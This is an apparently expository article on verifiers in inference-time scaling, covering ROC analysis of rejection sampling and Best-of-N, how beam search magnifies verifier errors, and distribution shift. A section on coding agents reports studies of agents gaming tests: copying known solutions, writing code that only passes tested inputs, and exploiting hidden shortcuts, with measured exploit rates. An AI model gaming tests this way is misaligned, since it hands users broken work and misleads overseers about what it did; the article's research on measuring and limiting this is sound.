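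If the threshold is low enough that everything passes, f and t are both 1 and the point is at the top right. Raising the threshold moves the point down and left towards the origin, where nothing passes. A score unrelated to correctness gives the diagonal t = f. A useful score gives a curve above the diagonal, and the area under that curve is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one.

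The acceptance formula depends on the verifier only through t/f, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for any one problem, the pass rate and the shape of the ROC curve fully determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and Best-of-N. As the threshold or N rises, both methods approach the same limit:

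limiting accuracy = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p),

where m is the slope of the curve at the origin. This is the acceptance formula with m in place of t/f. At a pass rate of 5%, a slope of 18 gives a limit of 49% and a slope of 180 gives 90%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin on the vertical axis and the limit is 100%.

### Rejection sampling or Best-of-N?

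Dorner and colleagues also proved that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as Best-of-N for the same average number of samples. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, which here means that answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct as answers with lower scores.

Rejection sampling has the advantage over best-of-N because it can stop early. It returns the first answer above the threshold and leaves the remaining samples for runs that need them. Best-of-N always draws N answers, even if the first is excellent, and returns the best of them even if all are poor. However, rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number of attempts and is harder to run in parallel.

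This advantage disappears if a system uses all N attempts. Iyengar compared ways to choose among up to 16 attempts by a coding agent on issues from SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to score the patches. For every N of 2 or more, returning the highest-scoring patch beat choosing at random among the patches above a threshold, at every threshold tested. With only one attempt, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt.

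When answers are either right or wrong, a concave curve also rules out inference-time reward hacking in Best-of-N, because accuracy never falls as N grows. Accuracy can fall only if part of the curve gets steeper, which means that some higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones. A verifier that gives its highest scores to flawed answers has such a curve.

### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

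At large N, the highest scores matter most, so accuracy depends on the slope of the verifier's curve near the origin. Verifiers can have very different slopes there even if their curves are identical elsewhere.

Take three invented verifiers and a problem with a pass rate of 10%. At one threshold, each accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and at all lower thresholds their curves coincide. They differ only in how they rank the answers above that threshold:

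- Verifier A mixes the correct and wrong answers evenly, so its slope at the origin is 8.
- Verifier B's top scores go to 40% of all correct answers and 1% of all wrong ones, so its slope is 40.
- Verifier C's top scores go to 1% of all wrong answers and no correct ones, so its slope is 0.

Dorner and colleagues' formula gives these accuracies for Best-of-N:

| N | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
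|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| 16 | 45% | 58% | 41% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% | 28% |
| 256 | 47% | 82% | 5% |

At N = 3 the three verifiers perform almost identically, and the areas under their curves are also close, at 0.85, 0.87 and 0.85. With many samples, however, accuracy stops improving with A, approaches 82% with B and approaches zero with C. Results also diverge under rejection sampling, but at the shared threshold it reaches 47% accuracy with all three verifiers, using 5.9 samples on average. Best-of-N with verifier A reaches only 32% at N = 6.

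Dorner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any accuracies observed up to a given budget, some verifier would produce nearly the same accuracies and then rise to 100% at larger budgets. If the limiting accuracy is below 100%, another would produce nearly the same accuracies and then fall to zero. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out the fall, but not the rise to 100%. These results concern what is logically possible, so they do not show how much real verifiers differ. They do mean that a test needs many wrong answers to be informative about large budgets. A, B and C differ on only 1% of wrong answers, so a sample of 100 wrong answers would contain about one that distinguishes them.

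One ordinary way to get a curve like C's is for the scores of wrong answers to vary more than those of correct answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat Best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions. If correct answers have the higher mean, the second sample helps. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, their highest scores eventually overtake those of correct answers, and accuracy falls towards zero. The crossover is at roughly

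N = exp((difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

With a difference in means of 1, the crossover is at about N = 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about N = 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change the forecast greatly. These values are only rough estimates of where the highest scores meet, and the best N may be different.

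### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory with Qwen and Llama models as generators and verifiers. They prompted each verifier to reason about an answer and then score it from 0 to 10. In most of the tests, they averaged five scores per answer. For a few questions, they sampled 1,000 answers, estimated each verifier's ROC curve and compared the accuracies the theory predicted with those from simulated runs.

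On one GSM8K question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, Best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for all the verifiers up to N = 3 and then diverged. On another question, rejection sampling beat Best-of-N at equal compute even though one verifier's curve was not fully concave. The predictions were very accurate, with errors below one percentage point on the second question. However, the researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curves and simulate the runs, so the close match confirms the formulas but does not show that they can forecast accuracy from a separate, smaller sample.

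They also ran rejection sampling and Best-of-N on the full GSM8K test set and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rejection sampling could use at most 25 samples per problem, and a problem with no accepted answer counted as wrong. Rejection sampling did better than Best-of-N at low compute, and the gap closed as compute increased. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter verifier performed equally well at low compute, but a clear gap opened at higher compute. The theorems apply to one problem at a time, so these results are useful evidence that the same patterns can appear in averages over many problems.

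### Resampling against unit tests

False acceptances became a prominent concern in 2024, after results on repeated sampling had raised hopes that weak models could match strong ones through many attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this idea in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to decide whether a solution was correct.

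Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, passing solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so even unlimited retries could not close the gap. One wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers, an error the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect, so it may be smaller on better-tested tasks.

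Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and no program a value of 0, and subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even though sampling carried no penalty. At high enough penalties, it was best not to try at all. But in some model families, accuracy fell much more slowly with further attempts, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was smaller.

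Answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct because easy problems soon produce an accepted answer and drop out, leaving the hard ones. This happens even though each attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success. Suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 20% and half have a pass rate of 1%, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 as before. An answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 68% of the time. That falls to 55% on the sixth attempt, 40% on the eleventh and 21% on the twenty-first.

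If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only while an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong. In this example, the system should stop after seven attempts. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, at least 80% of accepted answers must be correct to break even, so the system should not attempt these problems unless it can identify the easy ones. Beyond the best number of attempts, more problems get an accepted answer, but the average value to the user falls. This is inference-time reward hacking with a pass/fail verifier.

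### The false acceptance rate depends on the generator

Later work has clarified why weaker models did worse in these tests. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which was higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured f itself, the share of wrong solutions that pass, and found that it rose with ability across 17 models on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

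The two findings are compatible because strong models write far fewer wrong solutions. If, for illustration, the weaker model has a pass rate of 10% and the stronger one 90%, then with these values of f, about 12% of the weaker model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with 3% of the stronger model's. A stronger generator's accepted answers are therefore more trustworthy overall. But on a task that it rarely solves, its higher f could make acceptance less trustworthy than one would expect from the test suite's record with older models.

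Adjusting a scored verifier's threshold can correct for this. Iyengar compared wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would produce. A test suite has no threshold to adjust. The wording of a prompted judge's prompt can also change f.

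Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if it increases t/f, the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong ones. Iyengar drew judges at random from a pool of eight language models and compared one call with nine. On MATH-500, nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes often repeated the same mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting reduced false acceptances by a quarter and improved final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points at N = 64.

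### Agents that pass tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. It may sometimes pass the tests without doing the task, perhaps by copying a published solution or writing code that works only on the tested inputs. Such exploits are false acceptances, and retrying does not remove them.

Suppose 2% of attempts solve a task honestly and another 2% pass through an exploit. Then half of all passes are exploits. If honest success falls to 0.2% on a harder task and the exploit rate stays at 2%, about nine in ten passes are exploits. With up to 100 attempts at the harder task, the user receives an exploit 81% of the time, an honest solution 8% of the time and nothing 11% of the time.

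Measured exploit rates vary widely, partly because benchmarks measure different things:

- In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.
- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an average exploit rate of 6.5% in tasks where agents use tools.
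- In a survey, Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. In 63% of the successful runs, the auditing model judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

The Cursor figure is the closest to what a user of rejection sampling needs to know, because it is a share of passes. An exploit rate per attempt has to be compared with the rate of honest success. If every exploit passes and 6.5% of attempts are exploits, they make up about 7% of passes when honest success is 83%, but about three-quarters when honest success is 2%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also reports that making the test environment harder to exploit lowered the exploit rate to 0.8% without reducing task success. At 2% honest success, exploits would still make up 29%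 of passes.

An attempted exploit affects which answer is selected only if it passes the check. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 attempts at competitive-programming problems, four per problem, and found signs of hacking in 60 (8.6%). Of these, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general solution. With tests this strong, retrying until an attempt passes would rarely return an exploit.

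Many false passes involve no deliberate exploit. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long tasks and checked the results with held-out tests that combined several features. One system passed 97% of the ordinary tests and none of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits were rare, and much more often features worked separately but failed together. An incomplete program that passes raises f in the acceptance formula just as an exploit does.

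Some evidence suggests that exploits become more common as tasks get harder, which would make the problem worse than in the example with a constant 2%. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploits were rare in tasks with one or two linked steps and rose sharply at five. According to Rogero, the same benchmark showed that models that do not hack on standard tasks may hack on harder variants, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar results in 2026. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking among models that solved more problems, but could not rule out that these models would hack on harder problems. Low honest success is also realistic, since in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long software tasks, no system solved more than 30% on a single attempt.

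The evidence on whether newer models hack more is mixed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five agent benchmarks tended to rise from one model generation to the next, until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. Rogero notes that other findings also conflict. Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except in the GPT family, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models hacked less.

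These rates mostly come from runs that did not select among attempts, so they do not directly measure what happens as N grows. In *X-Coder*, researchers inspected all four attempts at each problem instead of choosing among them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* counts a task as a violation if any attempt at it was a violation. This count rises with the number of attempts even if agents behave no differently. For example, if 2% of attempts are violations, ten attempts per task would put the count at 18% of tasks.

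Retries may also not be independent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a hidden way to see the solution and a memory that carried over between games. Three of the five models used the exploit, often only after several games, and once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. An agent that remembers its earlier attempts could therefore exploit the tests more often as it retries, whereas the acceptance formula assumes a constant rate.

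Selection can also happen before the tests run. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, had an agent propose four or eight actions at each step of a command-line task, and a stronger language model chose one to carry out. Accuracy improved by 5–10%, and the agents followed instructions more closely and repeated failed commands less often. The stronger model was prompted to choose the action likely to make genuine progress, whereas a system that keeps whichever complete attempt passes the tests selects exploits along with honest solutions.

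## Why does step-by-step search magnify a verifier's errors?

In Best-of-N the verifier scores only finished answers, but in beam search its scores decide after each step which partial solutions the generator continues.

With a good verifier, step-by-step search can be far more powerful than Best-of-N. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each step right 80% of the time. A single sample is correct 0.8^10 ≈ 11% of the time, and a set of four samples contains a correct one 37% of the time. If the generator instead writes four candidates for each step, and a perfect verifier picks a right one whenever there is one, the solution is correct 98% of the time. But an imperfect verifier can make a mistake at every step. If it picks a wrong step 10% of the time when a right one is available, accuracy drops to 34%, slightly below the 37% that a perfect verifier would achieve by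 choosing among four complete solutions.

### One round of beam search

This example uses the egg problem again, with invented scores and a beam width of 2, which means the search keeps two partial solutions after each round.

| Candidate first step | Forgets the muffins? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell | No | 0.70 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used | No | 0.66 |
| 16 − 3 = 13 eggs to sell | Yes | 0.74 |
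| She sells the 13 eggs left after breakfast | Yes | 0.72 |

The search keeps the two steps that leave out the muffins. The generator then writes two continuations of each, and all four lead to the answer 26 unless one happens to correct the mistake. The verifier might give all four low scores, but the search still keeps two because it has nothing else to choose from. Best-of-N could still have selected a correct solution.

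The two survivors here make the same mistake in different words. Survivors can also become more alike in later rounds, because the continuations of one high-scoring partial solution may fill the beam. *SPLICE* (2026), which searches for better prompts rather than solutions, defines a beam as collapsed when every pair of survivors shares an ancestor other than the starting point.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how the losses accumulate. It calls a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. The search succeeds only if a viable candidate survives every round, so the probabilities of surviving each round are multiplied together. If each round has a 5% chance of losing the last viable candidate, the search still has one 60% of the time after 10 rounds and 36% after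 20. A beam of width w loses its last viable candidate only if at least w non-viable ones outrank all the viable ones, so a wider beam is safer if the verifier's errors are independent. It protects less when several candidates share a mistake that the verifier misses, as in the muffin example.

### Biases that build up

Even a small bias matters if it recurs at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The verifier correctly estimates each partial string's chance of success, except that it slightly overrates strings ending in a. A sampler picks each letter with probability proportional to these estimates.

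If the verifier overrates those strings by 10%, the sampler picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to see in 10 letters. In 1,000 letters, the sampler writes an average of 524 a's instead of 500, while the typical random variation is only 16. Every string is still correct, so in this example the bias distorts the mix of answers without lowering accuracy.

In another of their examples, the verifier's scores lag one step behind, so they reflect every step except the latest. All continuations of the same partial solution then tie, and the scores give no guidance for choosing among them, even though they would reveal a bad step one round later.

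Accuracy suffers if the verifier prefers an easy route when the problem requires a harder one. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) calculates how many candidates are needed for this preference to decide the result. Suppose the easy route requires one particular option out of three at each of four steps, and the generator chooses at random. Best-of-N needs 242 samples to have a 95% chance of including the easy route, because a single sample must make all four choices. Stepwise search needs only 8 candidates per step. Once the easy option appears at the first step, the verifier selects it and the search cannot go back. Stepwise search therefore finds high-scoring solutions with far fewer samples than Best-of-N, including solutions that the verifier scores highly by mistake.

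### How wide should the beam be?

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on the useful beam width. In their model, each candidate's score is its true quality plus noise. A pool of n candidates contains one correct candidate, whose quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by a gap D. Each candidate's noise is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

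The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, which is zero on average. The best wrong candidate has the luckiest of n − 1 draws, so the winner's curse raises its score by about

bias = s × √(2 log(n − 1)).

Dalal and colleagues argue that search helps as long as the quality gap exceeds this bias. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

largest useful pool = 1 + exp(D² ÷ 2s²).

This version of beam search generates k continuations for each of the k surviving candidates, so the pool size is n = k² and the largest useful width is the square root of n, rounded down.

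| D/s | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit is very sensitive to the verifier's quality. Raising D/s from 2 to 3 makes the useful pool about eleven times as large. The limit is also sensitive to the choice of approximation. For a pool of 16, the formula above gives a bias of 2.33s, but a more accurate formula in the same paper gives 1.77s. With that formula, a D/s of 2.33 would support about 60 candidates instead of 16, and a beam width of 7 instead of 4.

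### An experiment with two verifiers

Dalal and colleagues tested widths 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including maths, medicine and logic. They used three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and compared two ways of scoring steps. One was perplexity, which is lower when the generator assigns a text a higher probability, so lower perplexity earned a higher score. The other was Math-Shepherd, a PRM. At width 1, the generator writes one solution without any selection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

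| Generator | Scoring | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

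The choice of verifier mattered more than the width. With perplexity as the verifier, a width of 4 did not change Qwen's score and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the PRM, the same width raised scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

The drops are less certain than the gains. Llama's standard error was 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, and Mistral's was 1.6 and 2.7, so either drop could be due to chance. Each gain with the PRM is only about twice its standard error, assuming the runs are independent, but all three generators improved.

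The experiment is also a weak test of the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure D or s. They inferred from the accuracies that the largest useful width was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM, then described both results as consistent with the theory. They stopped at width 4 because a run on one subject took about a week on one GPU, so they did not find the largest useful width for the PRM.

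With perplexity scoring, Mistral's accuracy on high-school biology questions fell from 63.0% at width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In one selection among 12 candidates, a wrong path scored −3.0405 and beat the correct one, which scored −3.0496. Across 2,770 selections, the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other 44% of the time. The researchers take such narrow margins as a sign that the verifier cannot tell good candidates from bad ones, though candidates could also score alike because they are equally good.

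In 25 cases where width 1 was right and width 4 was wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the higher score. This is weaker evidence than it looks because only width 4 selects for high scores, so its solutions would tend to score higher whether they were right or wrong.

### What independent noise cannot explain

The formula marks the point where the best wrong candidate scores as high, on average, as the correct one. Search does not necessarily do harm beyond that point. To see whether it does, one has to compare the highest-scoring candidate with a random pick from the same pool. With D/s = 1, where the formula allows a pool of only 2.6, the model gives these probabilities:

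| Pool size | Random pick is correct | Highest-scoring candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% |

Selecting by score always beats picking at random, because the correct candidate's score has a higher mean and the same spread. The advantage over a random pick shrinks from 30 percentage points with 4 candidates to 7 with 100. With D/s = 2.33 and a pool of 16, which is the supposed limit, the correct candidate still gets the highest score 70% of the time.

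Accuracy falls as the pool grows in the table mainly because every added candidate is wrong. In practice, a larger pool usually contains more correct candidates. If 10% of candidates are correct whatever the pool size, and D/s is still 1, the highest-scoring candidate is correct 20% of the time with 4 candidates, 34% with 16 and 52% with 100. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that having only one correct candidate is the hardest case and that search may keep helping beyond their limit. Their warning that widening the beam further "actively degrades performance" does not follow from the model.

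Choosing at random among the candidates at each step would be equivalent to sampling a single solution. Search can therefore be less accurate than single sampling only if the verifier, on balance, chooses worse steps than a random draw would. As with Best-of-N, noise in the verifier's scores cannot cause this if it is independent and equally large for every candidate.

If the falls for Llama and Mistral are real, perplexity must favour wrong steps, at least among the highest scores. This is plausible because a generator may assign a high probability to a common mistake, and a step that merely repeats the question is easy to predict but makes no progress. The scores of wrong steps could also vary more than those of right ones, a pattern Yano and colleagues describe for Best-of-N.

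Lost diversity could make a verifier's errors more harmful by leaving no alternatives, but it does not alone make the surviving solutions less accurate than single samples. It better explains why search can do worse than Best-of-N, because it removes correct candidates that the final selection could have used.

### How much diversity pruning removes

Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) measured this loss in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*. Their generator, Dream-7B, is a diffusion language model, which starts with every word masked and fills in the text gradually, in no fixed order. On GSM8K, they had it develop eight candidates at a time. Halfway through and again at the end, they scored the candidates with a verifier trained on partial solutions and kept only the highest-scoring one.

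To see what the halfway cut had removed, they examined all eight candidates just before the final choice. The candidates averaged 1.75 distinct answers per problem, compared with 4.31 for eight independent samples. Coverage was 67.3%, compared with 81.1% for the independent samples, so even a perfect final verifier could not have made up the difference.

Guided search reached 65.2% accuracy. With about the same computation, Best-of-N reached 75.1% by using an outcome scorer, trained on finished solutions, to choose among independent samples. Guided search still beat majority voting (60.1%) and a single sample (about 43%).

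Pruning did the most damage early in the search. Zhan and colleagues used stored samples to estimate how often keeping only the top candidate would discard every candidate that led to a correct answer. The estimate was 46% at the earliest stage they examined and 20% at the last. Keeping four candidates lowered the risk to 10% at the middle stage and 6% at the last. The area under the verifier's ROC curve was 0.77 on nearly finished text but only 0.54 on almost fully masked text, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *PRM-BAS* (2025) likewise found that its PRM scored early steps less reliably, so it started with a wide beam and narrowed it later.

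More frequent pruning also lowered accuracy. With two cuts per solution, guided search solved 66.5% of GSM8K problems in a single run, and with eight it solved 59.4%. The extra cuts came when the verifier was less reliable, so the drop could come from their number, their timing, or both.

The MBPP programming tasks best isolate the harm from guidance, because the same verifier achieved 65.5% accuracy when it ranked finished programs and 50.9% when it guided their generation. On GSM8K, by contrast, lost diversity was only part of the problem. A gentler method, which resampled candidates according to their scores instead of keeping only the best, restored coverage to 77.9%, but accuracy was still only 65.5% because the verifier ranked finished solutions poorly. Most of these results come from diffusion-model searches that kept a single candidate, so the losses may be smaller in ordinary beam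 search, which keeps several.

### Tree search compared with Best-of-N

Dalal and colleagues compared beam search only with single sampling, so their results cannot show whether selecting at every step is better or worse than selecting once. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) made this comparison in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM developed for it on 23 sets of maths problems.

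| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 8 samples | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, 4 survivors with 6 continuations each | 71.9% | 210 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Greedy search keeps one partial solution after each step. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly completes partial solutions and uses the PRM's scores for the completed solutions to decide where to explore next. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution found so far. It reached a final answer only about half the time.

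No tree search method did significantly better than Best-of-N, though beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not do significantly worse. The average for Monte Carlo tree search was pulled down by one set of science and maths questions, on which it scored 31.7% and Best-of-N scored 74.0%. Without that set, Monte Carlo tree search would have averaged 73.0% and Best-of-N 72.6%, but Monte Carlo tree search used eleven times as many tokens.

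Increasing the candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not help greedy search. Better answers were available, with coverage of 79.8% at eight samples, but the PRM's scores did not reliably identify them. The correlation between those scores and final-answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This may be why Monte Carlo tree search, which uses only the scores of finished solutions, ranked best among the tree searches. The study covers only one generator and one PRM, and it shows that search used more compute without improving accuracy, not that wider search reduced accuracy.

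Joo and Klabjan tested beam widths of 4 and 16 with two small generators on four sets of maths problems, and compared each width with Best-of-N at the same number of parallel solutions, 16 or 64. At width 4, beam search beat Best-of-N in one of eight comparisons and lost in six. At width 16, it won four and lost three. Width 16 was more accurate than width 4 in all eight cases. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.6%. Some of these differences are small, and two of the problem sets have only 30 questions each. Still, the results don't suggest that accuracy starts to fall just above width 4, at least with the PRM they used.

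### Overfitting to the verifier in image generation

Image generators make it easier to see what a verifier rewards, because researchers can score the same picture in several ways. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) applied beam search to Infinity-2B, which builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. When the verifier was an aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive people will find an image, that score rose from 6.06 to 7.75, but CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, fell from 0.71 to 0.67. With CLIPScore as the verifier, CLIPScore rose to 0.86 but the aesthetic score fell to 5.86. Using ImageReward, a verifier trained on broader human preferences, lowered neither of these scores.

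Beam search did not overfit more than Best-of-N in this experiment. With the same number of images and the aesthetic verifier, Best-of-N also lowered CLIPScore to 0.67, but it raised the aesthetic score less, to 7.19.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that Best-of-N could overfit faster than step-by-step search. The paper searched for good starting noise for diffusion models, which turn random noise into images. When a classifier's confidence was used to select images, they became less varied as the search grew. Methods that made small changes to existing candidates partly avoided this, because they could not jump straight to the most extreme scores. Step-by-step search therefore does not always magnify a verifier's errors. The danger is greatest when each step permanently discards alternatives based on an unreliable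 score.

Overfitting to one measure also did not always make the images worse overall. When Ma and colleagues used the aesthetic verifier with Best-of-N, the images matched the prompt slightly less well, but their overall grade from a separate language model rose from 84.3 to 86.0 out of 100.

*Keystone* (2026) reports that the same schedule for pruning unfinished images gained far less with a reward model than with a better judge. Researchers can miss a verifier's errors if they also use it to evaluate the result. In an example from *Flash-BoN* (2026), different verifiers selected images for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". The image that ImageReward ranked first contained a banana, yet it had by far the highest ImageReward score of the selected images.

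## What happens when the problems differ from those the verifier was trained on?

Developers train a verifier on particular models' answers to particular problems, but often use it to score answers to other problems or from other models. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. A shift can make the verifier's mistakes more frequent, and stronger selection on its scores then returns more of the answers it misjudged. But verifiers also make mistakes on familiar problems, so worse results on new problems are not necessarily due to the shift.

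### Four kinds of shift

The new problems may be harder than the training problems or come from another subject, as when a verifier trained on maths scores answers about law. The answers may also come from a new generator that writes longer steps or makes different mistakes. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls the shift to harder questions "question OOD" (out of distribution) and the shift to another model's steps "step OOD". *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) points out that a process reward model (PRM) often faces both in practice, since it has to score new reasoning about unseen questions.

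Selection creates a further shift even when the problems and the generator stay the same. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline they measured to this shift. A mistake that a generator makes once in 10,000 answers is probably missing from 100 training answers to a problem, but probably appears in a pool of 10,000 samples. Beam search adds more unfamiliar text because the generator has to continue partial solutions it might rarely have written by itself.

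These shifts tend to occur together, and few experiments separate them. Hard problems also lower accuracy without any shift, because correct answers are rarer. To measure how much of a loss is due to shift, researchers have to test the verifier on the same problems after training it with and without similar ones.

### Holding out a difficulty level

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) made this comparison for problem difficulty in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and built an OVM and a PRM from each. They trained each OVM on its generator's own solutions, 50 per problem for GSM8K and 100 for MATH, and each PRM on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of solutions with automatically labeled steps.

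MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. The researchers left level 4 out of the training data and then tested on it, and they did the same with level 5 in a separate test. They ran these tests only with DeepSeekMath.

The comparison between beam search and repeated sampling was based on coverage. A beam search that ends with 32 solutions counted as 32 samples, although it generates roughly eight times as much text as 32 independent samples because it writes eight candidate steps for each partial solution it keeps.

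With one sample, beam search was usually well ahead, but repeated sampling improved faster with more samples. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points with one sample but trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at four samples. The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points.

| Verifier | Test problems | 1 sample | 32 samples |
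|---|---|---|---|
| OVM | Level 4, included in training | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| OVM | Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| OVM | Level 5, included in training | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| OVM | Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 |
| PRM | Level 4, included in training | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| PRM | Level 4, held out | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| PRM | Level 5, included in training | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| PRM | Level 5, held out | +5.0 | −39.1 |

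Most of the loss at 32 samples occurs even when no level is held out of the verifier's training. For the OVM, holding out the tested level adds 6.5 points to the loss on level 4 and 8.9 on level 5, each about a quarter of the total loss. For the PRM, it adds only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The test set has 500 problems in five levels, so 1.3 points is one or two problems.

The difficulty of a problem mattered more than whether the verifier had been trained on problems of that level. Even when training included all levels, the OVM's loss at 32 samples grew from 3.1 points on level 1 to 23.9 points on level 5.

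The verifier may not account for all of the extra loss on held-out levels. Yu and colleagues also trained the generator without the held-out level, so it may have written worse steps. Leaving out a level also makes the training set smaller. The level 4 test does not measure generalization to harder problems, because the training set still included level 5. A cleaner experiment would keep the generator fixed and retrain only the verifier.

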